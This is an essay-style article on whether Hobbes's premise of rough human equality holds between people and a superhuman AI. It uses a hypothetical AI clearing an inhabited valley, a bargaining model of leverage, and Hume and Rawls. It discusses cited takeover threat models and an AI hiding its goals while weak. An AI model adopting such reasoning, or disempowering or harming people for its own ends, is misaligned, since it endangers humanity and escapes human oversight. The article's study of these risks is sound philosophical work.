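# Hobbes's premise of rough equality and its failure between humans and superhuman AI

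## The argument and its terms

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), rested much of his case for law and morality on the claim that people are roughly equal in strength. Even the weakest can kill the strongest, he thought, so nobody is safe from anybody else and everyone has something to gain from a general truce. This claim of rough equality is plausible about human beings, but it may be false between human beings and a very advanced artificial intelligence. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) warned that intelligent machines threaten to end the roughly equal distribution of intelligence among members of society.

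Suppose an AI runs its own power stations and factories, and robots it builds maintain them. It wants to build more power stations and factories in a river valley where forty thousand people live. These people have some rifles, and nothing to sell that the AI could not make more cheaply itself. The AI bears them no malice, but before it clears the valley, it asks what reason it has to leave them there.

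A human conqueror who asked this would find answers quickly enough. The people might rebel, the conqueror's own soldiers might refuse to march, the neighbours might band together for fear of coming next, and dead farmers pay no taxes. None of that need apply to the AI. Written out in steps, the argument that nothing holds it back goes like this:

1. A Hobbesian reasoner, meaning an agent that accepts restraints only where accepting them serves its own ends, holds back only where holding back pays.
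2. Among people restraint does pay, because each can hurt or help the others.
3. People could neither hurt nor help a sufficiently superior AI.
4. Such an AI therefore has no reason for restraint towards people.
5. On a contractarian view, which makes moral duties out of the rules that self-interested agents would accept for mutual advantage, it therefore owes people nothing.

### What kind of claim each step is

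Step 1 is about motives, and taken alone it is true by definition. The substantive claim is the unstated premise that the AI in the valley is a Hobbesian reasoner. However strong the AI was, the argument would not apply if it was fond of the people there or kept its promises as a matter of character.

Step 2 describes human affairs, and it is less secure than it looks. People who can hurt one another have a reason to want an agreement, but they can equally have a reason to strike first. Hobbes expected this of equals in a state of nature, where agents have no common power above them to enforce agreements. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, reach a similar conclusion about people and AI systems of at least human level. They argue that under present law the two sides are probably in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by attacking, whatever the other does,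 although both would be better off at peace. No court could enforce a treaty between them, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach.

The step also depends on the unstated assumption that only the people's own powers can make restraint benefit the AI. If a rival AI would punish the seizure of the valley, for instance, the AI has a reason to hold back even from people who can do nothing to it.

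Step 3 is a forecast about a superhuman agent, meaning an AI far more capable than all of humanity at nearly every task that matters for power. That is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Salib and Goldstein define, following OpenAI's charter, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. An AGI might still need people for some tasks, such as mining copper. The forecast can be false one year and true a few years later, which matters for any bargain made in between. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, allow that an AI too weak to disempower people might make a mutually beneficial deal with them, but expect the deal to last only until the AI is capable of taking over.

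Step 4 is a conclusion about the AI's reasons, and only step 5 is about morality. Each step can be wrong even if the others are right. Someone could accept steps 1 to 4 and still think that clearing the valley would be a monstrous crime, or accept the contractarian theory and reject the forecast.

Common hopes about advanced AI conflict with different parts of the argument. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), which models relations between people and AI as a bargaining game, sorts these hopes into three views. The first is that AI will go on needing people. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thinks that people's care for other people gives them a lasting advantage, and if that advantage is worth something to the AI, step 3 is false. The second is that AI systems will stay subservient because humans set their goals, as the computer scientist Yann LeCun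 expects. In that case the AI would never have formed a rival plan for the valley. The third is that the outcome depends on the AI's care for humans, which would make the argument depend entirely on the premise behind step 1.

### Harm, reasons and wrongs

The claim that an AI would have no reason to spare us implies harm only if the AI also wants something and people are in the way. A walker with no reason to spare an anthill may still miss it because the path runs elsewhere. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that even a truly indifferent AI would have a reason to harm us, because the biosphere holds a lot of energy that the AI could consume to pursue its other goals better or faster. Ryan Greenblatt agrees with this much in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He writes that if AIs had effectively all power, did not care about people and had no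 outside incentive to keep them alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion.

Harm can also occur when step 4 is false. In the prisoner's dilemma that Salib and Goldstein describe, the AI would lose a lot in a war, so it has a strong reason to want peace, but it attacks anyway.

"The AI would do us no wrong" is a separate claim that depends on the moral theory in step 5. Hobbes thought that without a common power there is no law, and without law there is no injustice. By that standard, the AI commits no injustice when it clears the valley, and the people would commit none if they blew up its power stations first. Those who find the argument chilling tend to overlook this second consequence. Under this theory, neither the weak nor the strong have claims against each other, but the strong can do without them.

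### Leverage and the disagreement point

"Neither hurt nor help" covers three powers, and a party can have one without the others. Threat capacity is a party's power to harm another by force, whether with the rifles in the valley or through an army that comes to its aid. Sabotage power is the power to damage or stop what the other party depends on, such as electricity or data centres. Running its own power stations does not by itself protect the AI, since someone may still be able to cut the cable. A clerk who knows where the main switch is can have a great deal of sabotage power and hardly any threat capacity. Trading value is what a party can offer that the other cannot get more easily by other means. Leverage means all three together.

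The condition about cheaper means is important to the argument. The people in the valley can surely produce something, but it also has to be worth more to the AI than the ground under their houses. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* with the example of horses. It is not always profitable to give them enough hay to live on, and some go to the glue factory.

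Bargaining theorists measure the value of leverage against the disagreement point, which is what each party ends up with if they reach no agreement. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* notes that bargaining theory does not guarantee anyone the position they held before the other side arrived. If the AI can take the valley, then the people's disagreement point is whatever they would have left afterwards, not the life they have now. Disagreement need not mean war (the AI might divert the river), and the two sides need never negotiate. For the theory to apply, each side only has to affect the other. People affect the AI through the resources they supply and the losses they can cause, and the AI affects people through what it produces and what it uses up.

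A little algebra makes the comparison exact. Let G be what the valley is worth to the AI, F what it expects armed resistance to cost, S what it expects sabotage to cost, and T the most that the people could supply to it if it left them alone. Taking the valley yields G − F − S, and this is the AI's disagreement point. Leaving the people in place yields at most T. So restraint can pay only if

F + S + T > G.

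In an example with invented numbers, the valley is worth 100 to the AI, which would lose 30 to resistance and 50 to sabotage if it took the valley by force. It would therefore gain 20. The people's goods and labour are worth 40, so a deal is possible, and they need to hand over only a little more than 20 to keep their homes. If the AI then hardens its power lines and builds better robots, it might lose only 1 to resistance and 5 to sabotage, and the people's work might be worth only 2. The AI would then gain 94 by force, and the people could offer only 2, which is too little for a deal.

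In this second case the people can still hurt and help the AI a little, but that does them no good. Step 3 is therefore stronger than the argument needs, since their leverage only has to be smaller than the value of what the AI wants from them. But F and S are expected losses, so they can be large even when the people are unlikely to do serious damage. If everything the AI owns is worth a million on the same scale, a one-in-a-thousand chance that a saboteur destroys it all counts as a loss of 1,000, ten times the value of the valley. A very strong AI that was not quite sure of its safety might therefore still leave the people alone.

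### Contractarianism and contractualism

Contractarianism, the theory behind step 5, has its roots in Hobbes, and its best-known modern defenders include David Gauthier and Jan Narveson. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, Narveson names two motives for accepting morality: people are "vulnerable to the depredations of others", and they can all gain from cooperation. The vulnerability corresponds to threat capacity and sabotage power, and the gains correspond to trading value. An agent that is not vulnerable and has nothing to gain has no motive to accept morality.

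According to the same entry, parties to the contract must be able to contribute to what cooperation produces, or at least to threaten to destabilise it, and this requirement may exclude the severely disabled, the global poor and animals. The vulnerability objection is that a morality of this kind gives no protection to those who can neither help nor harm others. Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, answers that the objection presupposes a rule that only contributors may share in the benefits. In the argument about AI, humanity as a whole is in the position of the vulnerable.

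Gauthier, unlike some other contractarians, requires bargaining to start from a position that nobody has reached by making others worse off. The strong therefore can't start from whatever they can seize. But this requirement doesn't seem to help the people in the valley, because a rule for fair bargaining protects only those with whom somebody wants to bargain.

Contractualism, which has a confusingly similar name, descends from Rousseau and Kant. In the Harvard philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would rule it out. Whether an objection is reasonable depends on how the burden a principle puts on the objector compares with the burdens the alternatives put on others. If a principle lets the strong clear inhabited land at will, the people in the valley lose their homes and perhaps their lives, whereas the AI loses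 a building site if clearing is forbidden. The people can therefore reasonably reject the permissive principle, regardless of who is stronger, so clearing the valley is wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* distinguishes contractualism from contractarianism by why agents want to justify themselves to others. Contractarians treat this desire as strategic, a way to get others to serve one's interests, while contractualists treat it as a moral motive in its own right. Contractualism therefore has a good answer to step 5 but none to step 4. An AI without this motive could understand that the people have a reasonable objection and still send the bulldozers. It is not even clear that the AI would be doing wrong, because the entry counts the desire to justify oneself as part of being a moral agent, and an AI wholly without that desire might not be one.

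### The assumption that the AI does not care

So far the AI in the valley has had no care for anyone. Care here means the weight an agent gives to another's welfare for its own sake, apart from any return. Contractarians assume indifference on purpose, because they want to show that morality is rational even for people who don't care about others. They don't have to believe that people are really indifferent. In an argument about AI, the same assumption is a prediction about what AI will be like, and it may be wrong.

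A small error here could matter a great deal, because a superhuman agent would give up so little by sparing people. Yudkowsky imagines one that has enclosed the Sun in solar collectors. Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would reduce the energy it collects by about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, less than one part in two billion. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77.18 of his $170 billion, a request Arnault would refuse. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. He concludes that an extremely small motivation might be enough. The two agree that the sacrifice is trivial but disagree about whether the AI would have any reason to make it.

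Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that AIs which had seized power would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive. That figure includes AIs that would do so without caring about people, because outside parties, such as aliens who want humans to survive, would compensate them. He still expects about half of all living people to die if such a takeover happens, and puts the chance of extinction near 25%. Some would die during the takeover itself, when a faint preference for human survival would do little to protect them. A reader who replied to him put the chance that training leaves an AI with preferences that would spare people at about 1%. These figures are guesses, with no measurements to support them. Slight care also might not save the valley, since an AI could keep its former inhabitants alive in a shelter and use the land as planned.

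Whether AIs will care about people is a question of fact that depends partly on engineering. Hibbard found this hopeful because people can design the motives of machines, even though they must accept the competitive motives they themselves evolved with. Writing twenty years later, Bengio and colleagues would also welcome benevolent AIs, but say it is not clear how to create them with current training techniques. They also imply that good behaviour from weaker systems is limited evidence of benevolence, because an AI less powerful than humans would have reason to hide its goals. A Hobbesian reasoner may act much as a caring one would as long as it still has something to fear from people.

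## What Hobbes says about equality and irresistible power

Hobbes knew that his case for mutual restraint depended on people having reason to fear one another. More than once, when writing about God and about an imaginary man whom everyone else together could not resist, he asked what would follow if somebody had nothing to fear. His answer comes close to steps 3 and 4 of the argument about AI.

### How the weakest can kill the strongest

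Hobbes opens Chapter 13 of *Leviathan* by admitting that some people are plainly stronger or quicker-witted than others. He thinks these differences matter little, because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest". The weak man can do this by "secret machination", such as poisoning a cup or stabbing the strong man in his sleep, or by confederacy, which means joining forces with others. These allies are in the same danger as he is, so they have their own reasons to join him.

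Early critics rejected Hobbes's argument that the weak can match the strong by finding allies. Kinch Hoekstra, a historian of political thought, quotes several of them in his chapter "Hobbesian Equality" in *Hobbes Today* (2013), edited by S. A. Lloyd. William Lucy complained in 1657 that by this reasoning a fly could compete with a man, since a fly with enough company can do anything. James Tyrrell objected in 1692 that a strong man can also find allies, who may be as strong as he is, and then the gap grows. Hoekstra adds that if the weak need allies to match the strong, they are not equal as individuals. Tyrrell's objection is the most troublesome for people facing AI, because an AI could ally with other AIs or with copies of itself.

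Hobbes claims that people are even more equal in mind than in body. He says that prudence is only experience, and that people who attend equally to the same things for the same time gain equal experience. He adds, probably as a joke, that everybody is content with his own share of wisdom, and that there is ordinarily no better sign that something has been shared out equally. Hoekstra replies that many people think themselves unusually attractive, but it doesn't follow that they are all equally good-looking.

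The abilities Hobbes leaves out of this comparison matter more for AI than the ones he includes. He sets aside science, which he says very few people have, and the arts that depend on words. A superhuman agent would presumably excel at both. His point about equal time also fails if one mind runs faster than another. Hobbes had conceded this in the earlier *Elements of Law*, where he wrote that people of quick imagination "observe more in less time".

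A tighter version of the argument appears in *De Cive* (1642), published in English in 1651 as *Philosophical Rudiments Concerning Government and Society*. Hobbes starts with the fragility of the human body. When the body perishes, all its strength and wisdom perish with it, and even the weakest person can easily kill another. He defines equals as those "who can do equal things one against the other". Since he considers killing the greatest thing anyone can do to another, he concludes that people who can kill each other are equals.

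Hobbes's definition of equals as those who can kill each other ignores how likely each is to succeed. Tyrrell gave the example of Pope Adrian IV, who was said to have choked on a fly in his drink. If the fly had done it on purpose, Tyrrell wrote, the fly and the Pope would be equal by nature. The definition also relies on the fact that a person's wisdom dies with the body, which may not be true of machines. If an AI keeps copies of itself in many places, destroying one of them does not destroy its wisdom.

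### How much inequality the argument can bear

Hoekstra imagines two people, Alpha and Gamma, who might fight in the state of nature. Alpha has a 6 in 10 chance of killing Gamma, and Gamma has only a 4 in 10 chance of killing Alpha. This inequality matters because Gamma may back off when Alpha advances to take something, and over time people like Alpha will tend to dominate.

But being on top may not keep Alpha alive. If he fights once a day and has only a 1 in 10 chance of dying each time, his chance of surviving seven days is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, so he will probably be dead within a week. Hobbes draws this conclusion in *De Cive* without the arithmetic. He says the war of all against all is perpetual because the fighters are equal and so "it cannot be ended by victory". He adds that the conqueror faces so much danger that it would be a miracle if even the strongest died of old age. In chapter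 14 of *Leviathan* he says that nobody in this condition is secure, "how strong or wise soever he be".

The argument fails for an agent that is very unlikely to lose. By the same formula, an agent with a one-in-a-million chance of dying in each fight could fight every day for a century and still have a 96% chance of being alive. For that agent, victory would practically end the war. Hobbes says that anyone who wants to stay in the state of nature contradicts himself, since everyone desires his own good and perpetual war is good for nobody. But an agent that can expect to keep winning could want to stay there without contradicting itself.

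Hoekstra considers an attempt to rescue equality by treating death as an infinite loss, but finds it hard to square with how people behave or with what Hobbes says about them. On this reading, a 1 in 10 chance of death is as bad as a 9 in 10 chance, so Alpha and Gamma have equally strong reasons to want peace. But people will cross a busy road to get sweeter fruit, and Hobbes thought that some prefer death to dishonour. An AI with a very long future might be more cautious, as in the earlier example of the saboteur, but a finite loss multiplied by a small enough probability is still small.

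Hoekstra concludes that Hobbes's case for government doesn't require people to be equal, only vulnerable enough to prefer a common power to a string of violent encounters. The case would fail if natural inequalities were "overwhelming, widespread, and manifest".

### From equality to war

In chapter 13, Hobbes presents equality as a cause of conflict before he makes it part of the solution. People of equal ability have equal hope of getting what they want, so if two of them want the same thing and cannot both have it, they become enemies. Anyone who plants a field or builds a house must expect others to join forces and take it, perhaps along with his life, and whoever takes it then faces the same danger from the next invader. Hobbes calls the resulting distrust "diffidence". He considers the most reasonable protection against it to be "anticipation", which means mastering as many people as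 possible, by force or trickery, before they do the same.

Some people also enjoy conquest for its own sake and carry it further than their safety requires. Those who would be content with modest bounds therefore have to expand too, or they will not last. The result is a war of everyone against everyone. This war can include periods without fighting, since Hobbes compares it to foul weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two.

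Hobbes says a person should practise anticipation, mastering others until he sees "no other power great enough to endanger him". So while people could still defeat an AI, by his reasoning each side should try to subdue the other first. Theorists of war now model this predicament as a shift in power. Once nobody could endanger the AI, it would no longer need to attack anyone for safety. But Hobbes also lists competition for gain and the wish for reputation as causes of quarrel. Even an AI that cared nothing for reputation might compete for land, as it does in the valley.

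It would also lack Hobbes's main reason for joining a society, which is fear. In *De Cive* Hobbes grants that mutual help makes life better, but he thinks people can get the same benefits more easily by ruling others. He hopes nobody will doubt that, "if all fear were removed", people would by nature pursue dominion far more greedily than society.

### A power that nobody can resist

The first chapter of *De Cive* already discusses what happens when equality fails. Hobbes writes that the winner of a fight may rightly force the loser to give some security for his future obedience, as a healthy man may do to a sick one or an adult to a child. He argues that our right to protect ourselves as we see fit comes from our danger, which comes from our equality, so it makes sense to use an advantage while it lasts. He thinks nothing could be more absurd than to let a weak opponent go and so make him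 "both an enemy and a strong one". He concludes that in the state of nature "a sure and irresistible power confers the right of dominion".

Hobbes derives the right from danger and danger from equality, but in chapter 15 of the same book he explains why someone too powerful to be in danger would still have it. He argues that by nature everyone has a right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else. People had to give up this right because they were roughly equal, and equals who all insisted on ruling would destroy one another. But if one man were so powerful that all the rest "with joined forces could not have resisted him", he would have had no reason to give it up and would have kept the right the others surrendered. Chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature*, repeats the argument more briefly.

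For Hobbes, a right is only a liberty to act, and it doesn't by itself put anyone else under a duty to cooperate. The duty to obey an irresistible power comes instead from hope and fear. Hobbes says that the weaker party, "despairing of his own power to resist, cannot but yield". Presumably the duty would lapse if the weak found a way to resist.

Hobbes has God in mind, and he uses the argument to explain why good people suffer. His chief example is Job, a blameless man whom God allows to lose almost everything. When Job complains, God asks where Job was when God laid the foundations of the earth, and does not accuse him of any sin. Hobbes takes this to mean that God's right to afflict people comes from his power alone, and that God could justly afflict them even if they had never sinned, as he afflicts animals, which cannot sin.

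A ruler whom people could not resist "with joined forces" would be safe from confederacy, but could still be vulnerable to secret machination. In a passing remark about oaths, Hobbes imagines a man who is safe from both because he could see through any plot his subjects made and was too strong for any human force to oppose. Such a ruler could do without oaths, since he could discover and punish any broken promise. No man like this has existed, but an AI that could watch and understand everything people did might come close. An AI that could beat every army on Earth would still fall short if it could not identify the clerk who was about to turn off the main switch.

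Hobbes's warning about letting the weak go free could apply to an AI that had already defeated humanity, which could follow it by leaving no survivors free to rebuild. It could also apply to people, who now have AI systems in their power while those systems grow stronger. *De Cive* describes a similar case, in which a mother in the state of nature may raise her newborn child or abandon it. If she raises it, Hobbes says, we must suppose she does so on condition that it will obey her when grown, because nobody would nourish someone who was to become both strong and an enemy. He would probably advise AI developers to secure obedience early. But his grown child is at most roughly the mother's equal, and the condition would give her little protection if the child might grow up irresistible.

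### Why the irresistible man rules instead of killing

In Chapter 31, Hobbes says there would have been no reason why the irresistible man should not have "ruled, and defended both himselfe, and them, according to his own discretion". Hobbes has just described how ordinary people, lacking such a man, agree to set up a sovereign to rule and defend them. The irresistible man could do the sovereign's job without anybody's consent. Hobbes's account offers other people little reassurance, because being entitled to defend them does not oblige the man to do so, and a right that includes "afflicting men at his pleasure" would seem to cover killing them.

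Hobbes also assumes that a ruler has a use for subjects. In chapter 20 he quotes the biblical prophet Samuel, who says a king will take his people's sons to drive his chariots and bring in his harvest, and their daughters to cook and bake for him. In a passage from chapter 10 that Hoekstra quotes, Hobbes says that a reputation for power attracts people who need protection, and that their service makes the powerful man more powerful still. Even the strongest man has to eat and sleep, so he has good reason to keep some people alive. An AI with its own power stations and robots would not need people to serve it in these ways.

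Hobbes says that God gains nothing from worship, so self-interest cannot explain why God would defend anyone. Chapter 31 of *Leviathan* says that God's right to rule belongs to him "not as Creator, and Gracious; but as Omnipotent". A believer who expects God's protection therefore relies on his goodness, which is separate from his right to rule. An irresistible AI would have the power, but whether it also had anything like the goodness would depend on how people had built it.

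Hobbes's account of human power over animals may be a closer parallel. He thought people could not make covenants with animals, and in *De Cive* they may tame the useful ones and "destroy the rest by a perpetual war as dangerous and noxious". Unlike animals, people could at least understand an AI's commands and promise to obey them, but this would help them only if the AI wanted something it could command them to do.

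### What victor and vanquished owe each other

In chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, *Of Dominion Paternall and Despoticall*, Hobbes argues that a victor's right over the losers of a war comes from a covenant, not from winning. To escape death, the loser promises that the victor may use him at will for as long as the victor lets him live and move about freely. Hobbes insists that the fear behind the promise does not cancel it. People who set up a sovereign by agreement also act from fear, he says, though they fear one another.

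Until he has made this promise, the loser owes nothing, and a captive in chains may break out and "justly" kill his captor. The victor owes nothing either, even to someone who has surrendered. Giving quarter, in Hobbes's account, only postpones the decision whether to kill. The loser's life is secure, and his service due, only when the victor trusts him with his bodily liberty. Even then, the master may take his goods, labour and children. If the master kills him for disobeying, the servant cannot complain of an injury, because he has authorised whatever the master does.

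The victor makes this bargain because he gets a worker whom he need not keep in chains. Hobbes remarks in *De Cive* that binding a man is a plain sign that one does not trust any other obligation to hold him. The loser's promise is worth something because he can do useful work and because, without the promise, he might run away or murder his master. In the terms of the argument about AI, he has trading value and some threat capacity. The people in the valley could offer to submit on the same terms, but the AI has no work for them and they have no way to kill it.

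This may also explain why chapter 20 requires a covenant and chapter 31 does not. A human victor's defeated enemies could still harm him, so their promise makes him safer, while a man with irresistible power is already safe without one. Hobbes does not discuss the difference, but this reading makes the two chapters consistent.

Hobbes has only practical advice for those on the losing side. In chapter 17 he says that no particular number of people is enough for safety, since the number needed depends on how strong the enemy is. In chapter 20 he writes that when a group is plainly too weak to defend itself even if united, each member may save his own life as he thinks best, by running away or submitting.

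### Laws of nature for someone with nothing to fear

Hobbes recognises moral rules that hold in the state of nature, which he calls laws of nature. He derives them from what reason recommends for peace and self-preservation. Several seem as if they might protect people from an irresistible agent.

One of Hobbes's laws of nature, in chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, requires everyone to acknowledge others as equals by nature. Hobbes adds that this holds even if nature has made people unequal, because people who think themselves equal will accept peace only "upon equal terms". The law therefore applies to unequals, but the reason behind it is that the proud will otherwise face a war. An AI that would win that war with almost no losses has no need to make peace on terms the other side likes.

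In another law, Hobbes condemns the man who keeps things which "to himself are superfluous, and to others necessary". This description would fit an AI that refused to spare the small amount of sunlight Earth needs. The penalty Hobbes mentions is exclusion from society, as builders throw away a stone too irregular to fit the wall. Exclusion is serious for a human, but an AI that depends on nobody could ignore it.

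The law against cruelty is the most durable. Hobbes defines cruelty as revenge that aims at no future good. In *De Cive* he says that this law, unlike most, holds even in war, because he cannot see how cruelty could advance peace or preserve anyone. One of his reasons for the law is that hurting people without reason leads to war, which would not trouble an irresistible agent. But he also holds that triumph over another's pain serves no end and is therefore unreasonable, and this applies to the strong as much as to the weak. So Hobbes gives the AI a reason not to torment people for nothing. Clearing the valley for power stations is not cruelty in his sense, however, because the AI has an end in view. Hobbes also describes a restraint that he calls a matter of honour. When people lived in small families and thought robbery honourable, he writes, robbers were expected to leave their victims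 alive and let them keep their farm tools.

Hobbes's allowance for safety probably does not show that he thinks the laws of nature bind the strong. He says that the laws always oblige us in conscience, but that we have to act on them only "when it may be done with safety", since people who keep them among people who don't will fall prey to the others. One could argue that an irresistible agent is always safe, so it has no excuse and the laws bind it most strictly. But in the same passage Hobbes says we must observe the laws whenever doing so seems to serve the end for which they exist. That end is peace and one's own preservation, and a superhuman AI does not need people's cooperation for either.

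The same difficulty arises for promises. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes replies to "the fool", who thinks it reasonable to break a promise when doing so benefits him, above all when the gain would put him beyond the power of other men. Hobbes answers that in a state of war nobody can hope to survive without confederates, and nobody would knowingly keep a promise-breaker as one. If the fool gets away with it, he does so through other people's mistakes, which he could not have counted on. This is a good reply to a human fool, but an AI that needed no confederates and could reliably foresee that its betrayal would succeed could accept all of it and still break its promise. The argument would therefore give such an AI no reason, once it was irresistible, to keep a treaty it had made earlier.

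### Whether equality is a fact or a stipulation

Hoekstra argues that equality in Hobbes is mainly an attitude he wants people to adopt for the sake of peace, rather than a claim about what they can do to each other. He points out that Hobbes names four natural faculties (strength, experience, reason and passion) and describes people as unequal in all of them. François Peleau, a young French correspondent, made a similar objection to Hobbes in 1656, mentioning the sick, the insane and the very timid.

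According to Hoekstra, Hobbes didn't believe in the equality he asserted, but asserted it to attack pride. People who think themselves naturally superior provoke others, who will fight rather than accept a low place. In *The Elements of Law* Hobbes concludes that men "ought to admit amongst themselves equality", which tells them to acknowledge equality rather than claiming that they are equal. He also thought that nobody should teach the doctrine of natural aristocracy, even if it were true, because it gives people pretexts for disturbing the peace.

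Some texts fit this reading less well than others. The argument from the brittle body offers evidence for a factual claim, and Hobbes's war could hardly be perpetual unless the danger in it was real. In *Hobbes on Human Equality*, Izukura distinguishes Hobbes's claim that natural equality is a cause of war from his claim that equality of rights is a condition of peace, and finds some of Hobbes's supporting arguments ambiguous or inconsistent with one another. Hobbes probably meant both claims and did not always keep them apart.

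If equality is a fact about human bodies, it does not extend to a superhuman AI. If it is a stipulation, people and AI systems could agree to treat each other as equals whatever the facts were, but they would still need a reason to agree. Hobbes's reason is that those who feel slighted will fight. However much people resented an AI's rule, the AI would have to care only if their resentment could harm its interests. Hoekstra's own reading also depends on a fact about vulnerability, since he says that the need for agreement arises only where everyone is vulnerable to death at the hands of others.

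The stipulation could matter while each side can still hurt the other, and it would then apply to people as much as to AI systems. Developers who refused to make terms with AI systems of roughly human power would be guilty of what Hobbes calls pride. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give such systems rights for the sake of human safety is quite Hobbesian in this respect.

### Might, right and the Melians

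Hobbes had met the problem of unequal power long before he wrote *Leviathan*. In 1629 he published a translation of Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War*. It includes a debate between Athenian envoys and the leaders of Melos, a small island that Athens wants to subdue. The Athenians refuse to discuss whether their demand is just. In Hobbes's version, they say that people agree on justice only "when the necessity is equal". Otherwise, those with "odds of power" take as much as they can, and the weak have to accept the best terms they can get.

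*Thomas Hobbes's Machiavellian moments* (2010) finds an evident similarity between the Athenian view and Hobbes's later claim that there is no justice without a sovereign, and criticizes interpreters of *Leviathan* for hardly ever mentioning the dialogue. The similarity is real but inexact, because Hobbes's claim is about the absence of a common power and would hold even between equals. His account of irresistible power is closer to the Athenian position, but the Athenians set aside the question of right, while Hobbes argues that the irresistible party has right on its side. Thucydides wrote the speech he gives the Athenians, and Hobbes only translated it.

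Hobbes repeatedly condemned wars for glory, enrichment or dominion. In one late work he remarked that the subjects of kings who imitate Alexander the Great do not always live comfortably, and that such kings seldom enjoy their conquests for long. Malcolm (2016), in *Thomas Hobbes*, an essay on his thought, notes that many writers on international relations have portrayed him as defending wars of aggression, and calls the charge "demonstrably false". Hobbes did allow conquest for security, saying in chapter 17 of *Leviathan* that states with no other way to be safe may justly subdue their neighbours. But in his theory, superior strength alone gives no human being a right to rule another. The weak have the same natural right as the strong, and even a complete victory gives the victor no dominion until the losers promise to obey.

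Like Hobbes's remark about Alexander, the Melians' argument appeals to what usually happens to conquerors. Since the Athenians will talk only about advantage, the Melians argue that everyone gains if people in danger can plead reason and equity and get some benefit from it. They say this concerns Athens most of all, because by its treatment of Melos it will teach others how to take revenge on it if it should ever "chance to miscarry". The argument requires only that the strong consider the possibility of one day being weak. An AI that had only humans to think about might dismiss that possibility, but one that expected to meet a stronger AI could not.

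## Whether the powerful owe anything to the powerless

Step 5 of the argument about AI infers that an agent with no reason to hold back from people owes them nothing. A century after Hobbes, the Scottish philosopher David Hume described a case that serves as a counterexample. In section 3 of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines a species of rational creatures living among human beings, so weak in body and mind that they cannot resist people or make them feel the effects of their resentment, even under the worst provocation. Hume thinks people would not, strictly, "lie under any restraint of justice" towards these creatures, who could have no rights or property against such masters. But he thinks "the laws of humanity" would still bind people to treat them gently.

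### Gentle treatment without rights

A superhuman AI would put people in the position of Hume's creatures, who depend entirely on the goodwill of the powerful. The forty thousand inhabitants of the valley would keep their homes only as long as the AI allowed it. The AI could take the land without injustice, since they would have no property rights in it, but the duty to be humane would presumably require it to house them decently somewhere else. This is far more than step 5 allows them, yet few people would be content with it. Lina Eriksson (2024), a philosopher at Gothenburg, writes that many find it deeply unjust to leave the severely ill or disabled to die, to live in misery or to depend on other people's shifting goodwill.

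Duties of humanity need not be weaker than duties of justice, however. The economist Robert Sugden (2019), in *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection*, bases this point on Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, where Hume says that a rich man has a moral obligation to give some of what he does not need to people in want. Sugden thinks that, for Hume, a father's duty to look after his children is as strict as the duty to repay a debt. He adds that every parish in eighteenth-century Britain had a legal duty to relieve its destitute, paid for by a local property tax, and that Hume may have seen this as putting the duty of humanity into law.

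On Sugden's reading, the two kinds of duty differ in where the feelings behind them come from. Sympathy with a starving person directly produces the feeling that one ought to help. Nobody naturally feels that they ought to repay a rich miser, so the duty of justice has to come from seeing the value of a general rule about debts.

Both duties rest on feelings that an AI may lack. Hume writes that our final moral verdicts depend on an internal sense that nature has made universal in the whole species. He means the human species, which does not include AIs. If an AI without sympathy cleared the valley and left the inhabitants to die, human onlookers would condemn it. For Hume, an act's viciousness consists entirely in this condemnation, so he could call the AI's conduct wrong. But the AI would have no such feeling to restrain it.

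Even agents who have humane feelings may not act on them. Hume says that Europeans' great superiority over the native peoples of America tempted them to imagine themselves in the position of the masters in his example, and made them "throw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". His wording implies that they were mistaken about their position. That may be why he accuses them of injustice as well as cruelty, although Sugden points out that Hume never explains the charge. Hume also says that men in many countries have been strong enough to hold women in something like slavery, but he thinks women usually break up this confederacy of men through charm and skilful persuasion. So someone who would lose every fight may still have more power than the creatures in Hume's example.

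### Rawls and rough similarity of powers

The American philosopher John Rawls adopted Hume's conditions in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) as the circumstances of justice, the conditions under which people need principles of justice and can use them. One is that people are similar enough in their powers that no one can dominate the rest. Nussbaum (2005) stresses that Rawls considers this rough equality essential to his theory and treats it as his counterpart to the state of nature. This condition would not hold if a superhuman agent could dominate everyone.

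Rawls does not conclude that such an agent may do as it likes. He writes, in a passage Sugden quotes, that we should not expect any account of justice "to cover all cases of right and wrong". He also denies that a rule giving each party what it could win by threats would be a conception of justice. In his theory, people choose principles from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own strength or place in society. Anyone who did not know whether they were the AI or one of the forty thousand would hardly choose a rule that let the stronger party clear the valley.

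It is therefore unclear why Rawls also needs rough equality. In Hobbes's theory, the strong have a reason to accept terms because others are a danger to them, but Rawls's parties already have a reason because they do not know who is strong. Keeping the condition limits whose relations the principles cover before anyone has chosen them. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum has criticised the social contract tradition for this limit when writing about disability and animals, and in *Beyond the Social Contract* (2003) she turned to global justice, where rich and poor countries are unequal in power. Someone who agrees with her can keep the veil of ignorance and drop the condition, and Rawls's method would then protect people from an AI as well as from each other.

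### The vulnerability objection and those who accept its conclusion

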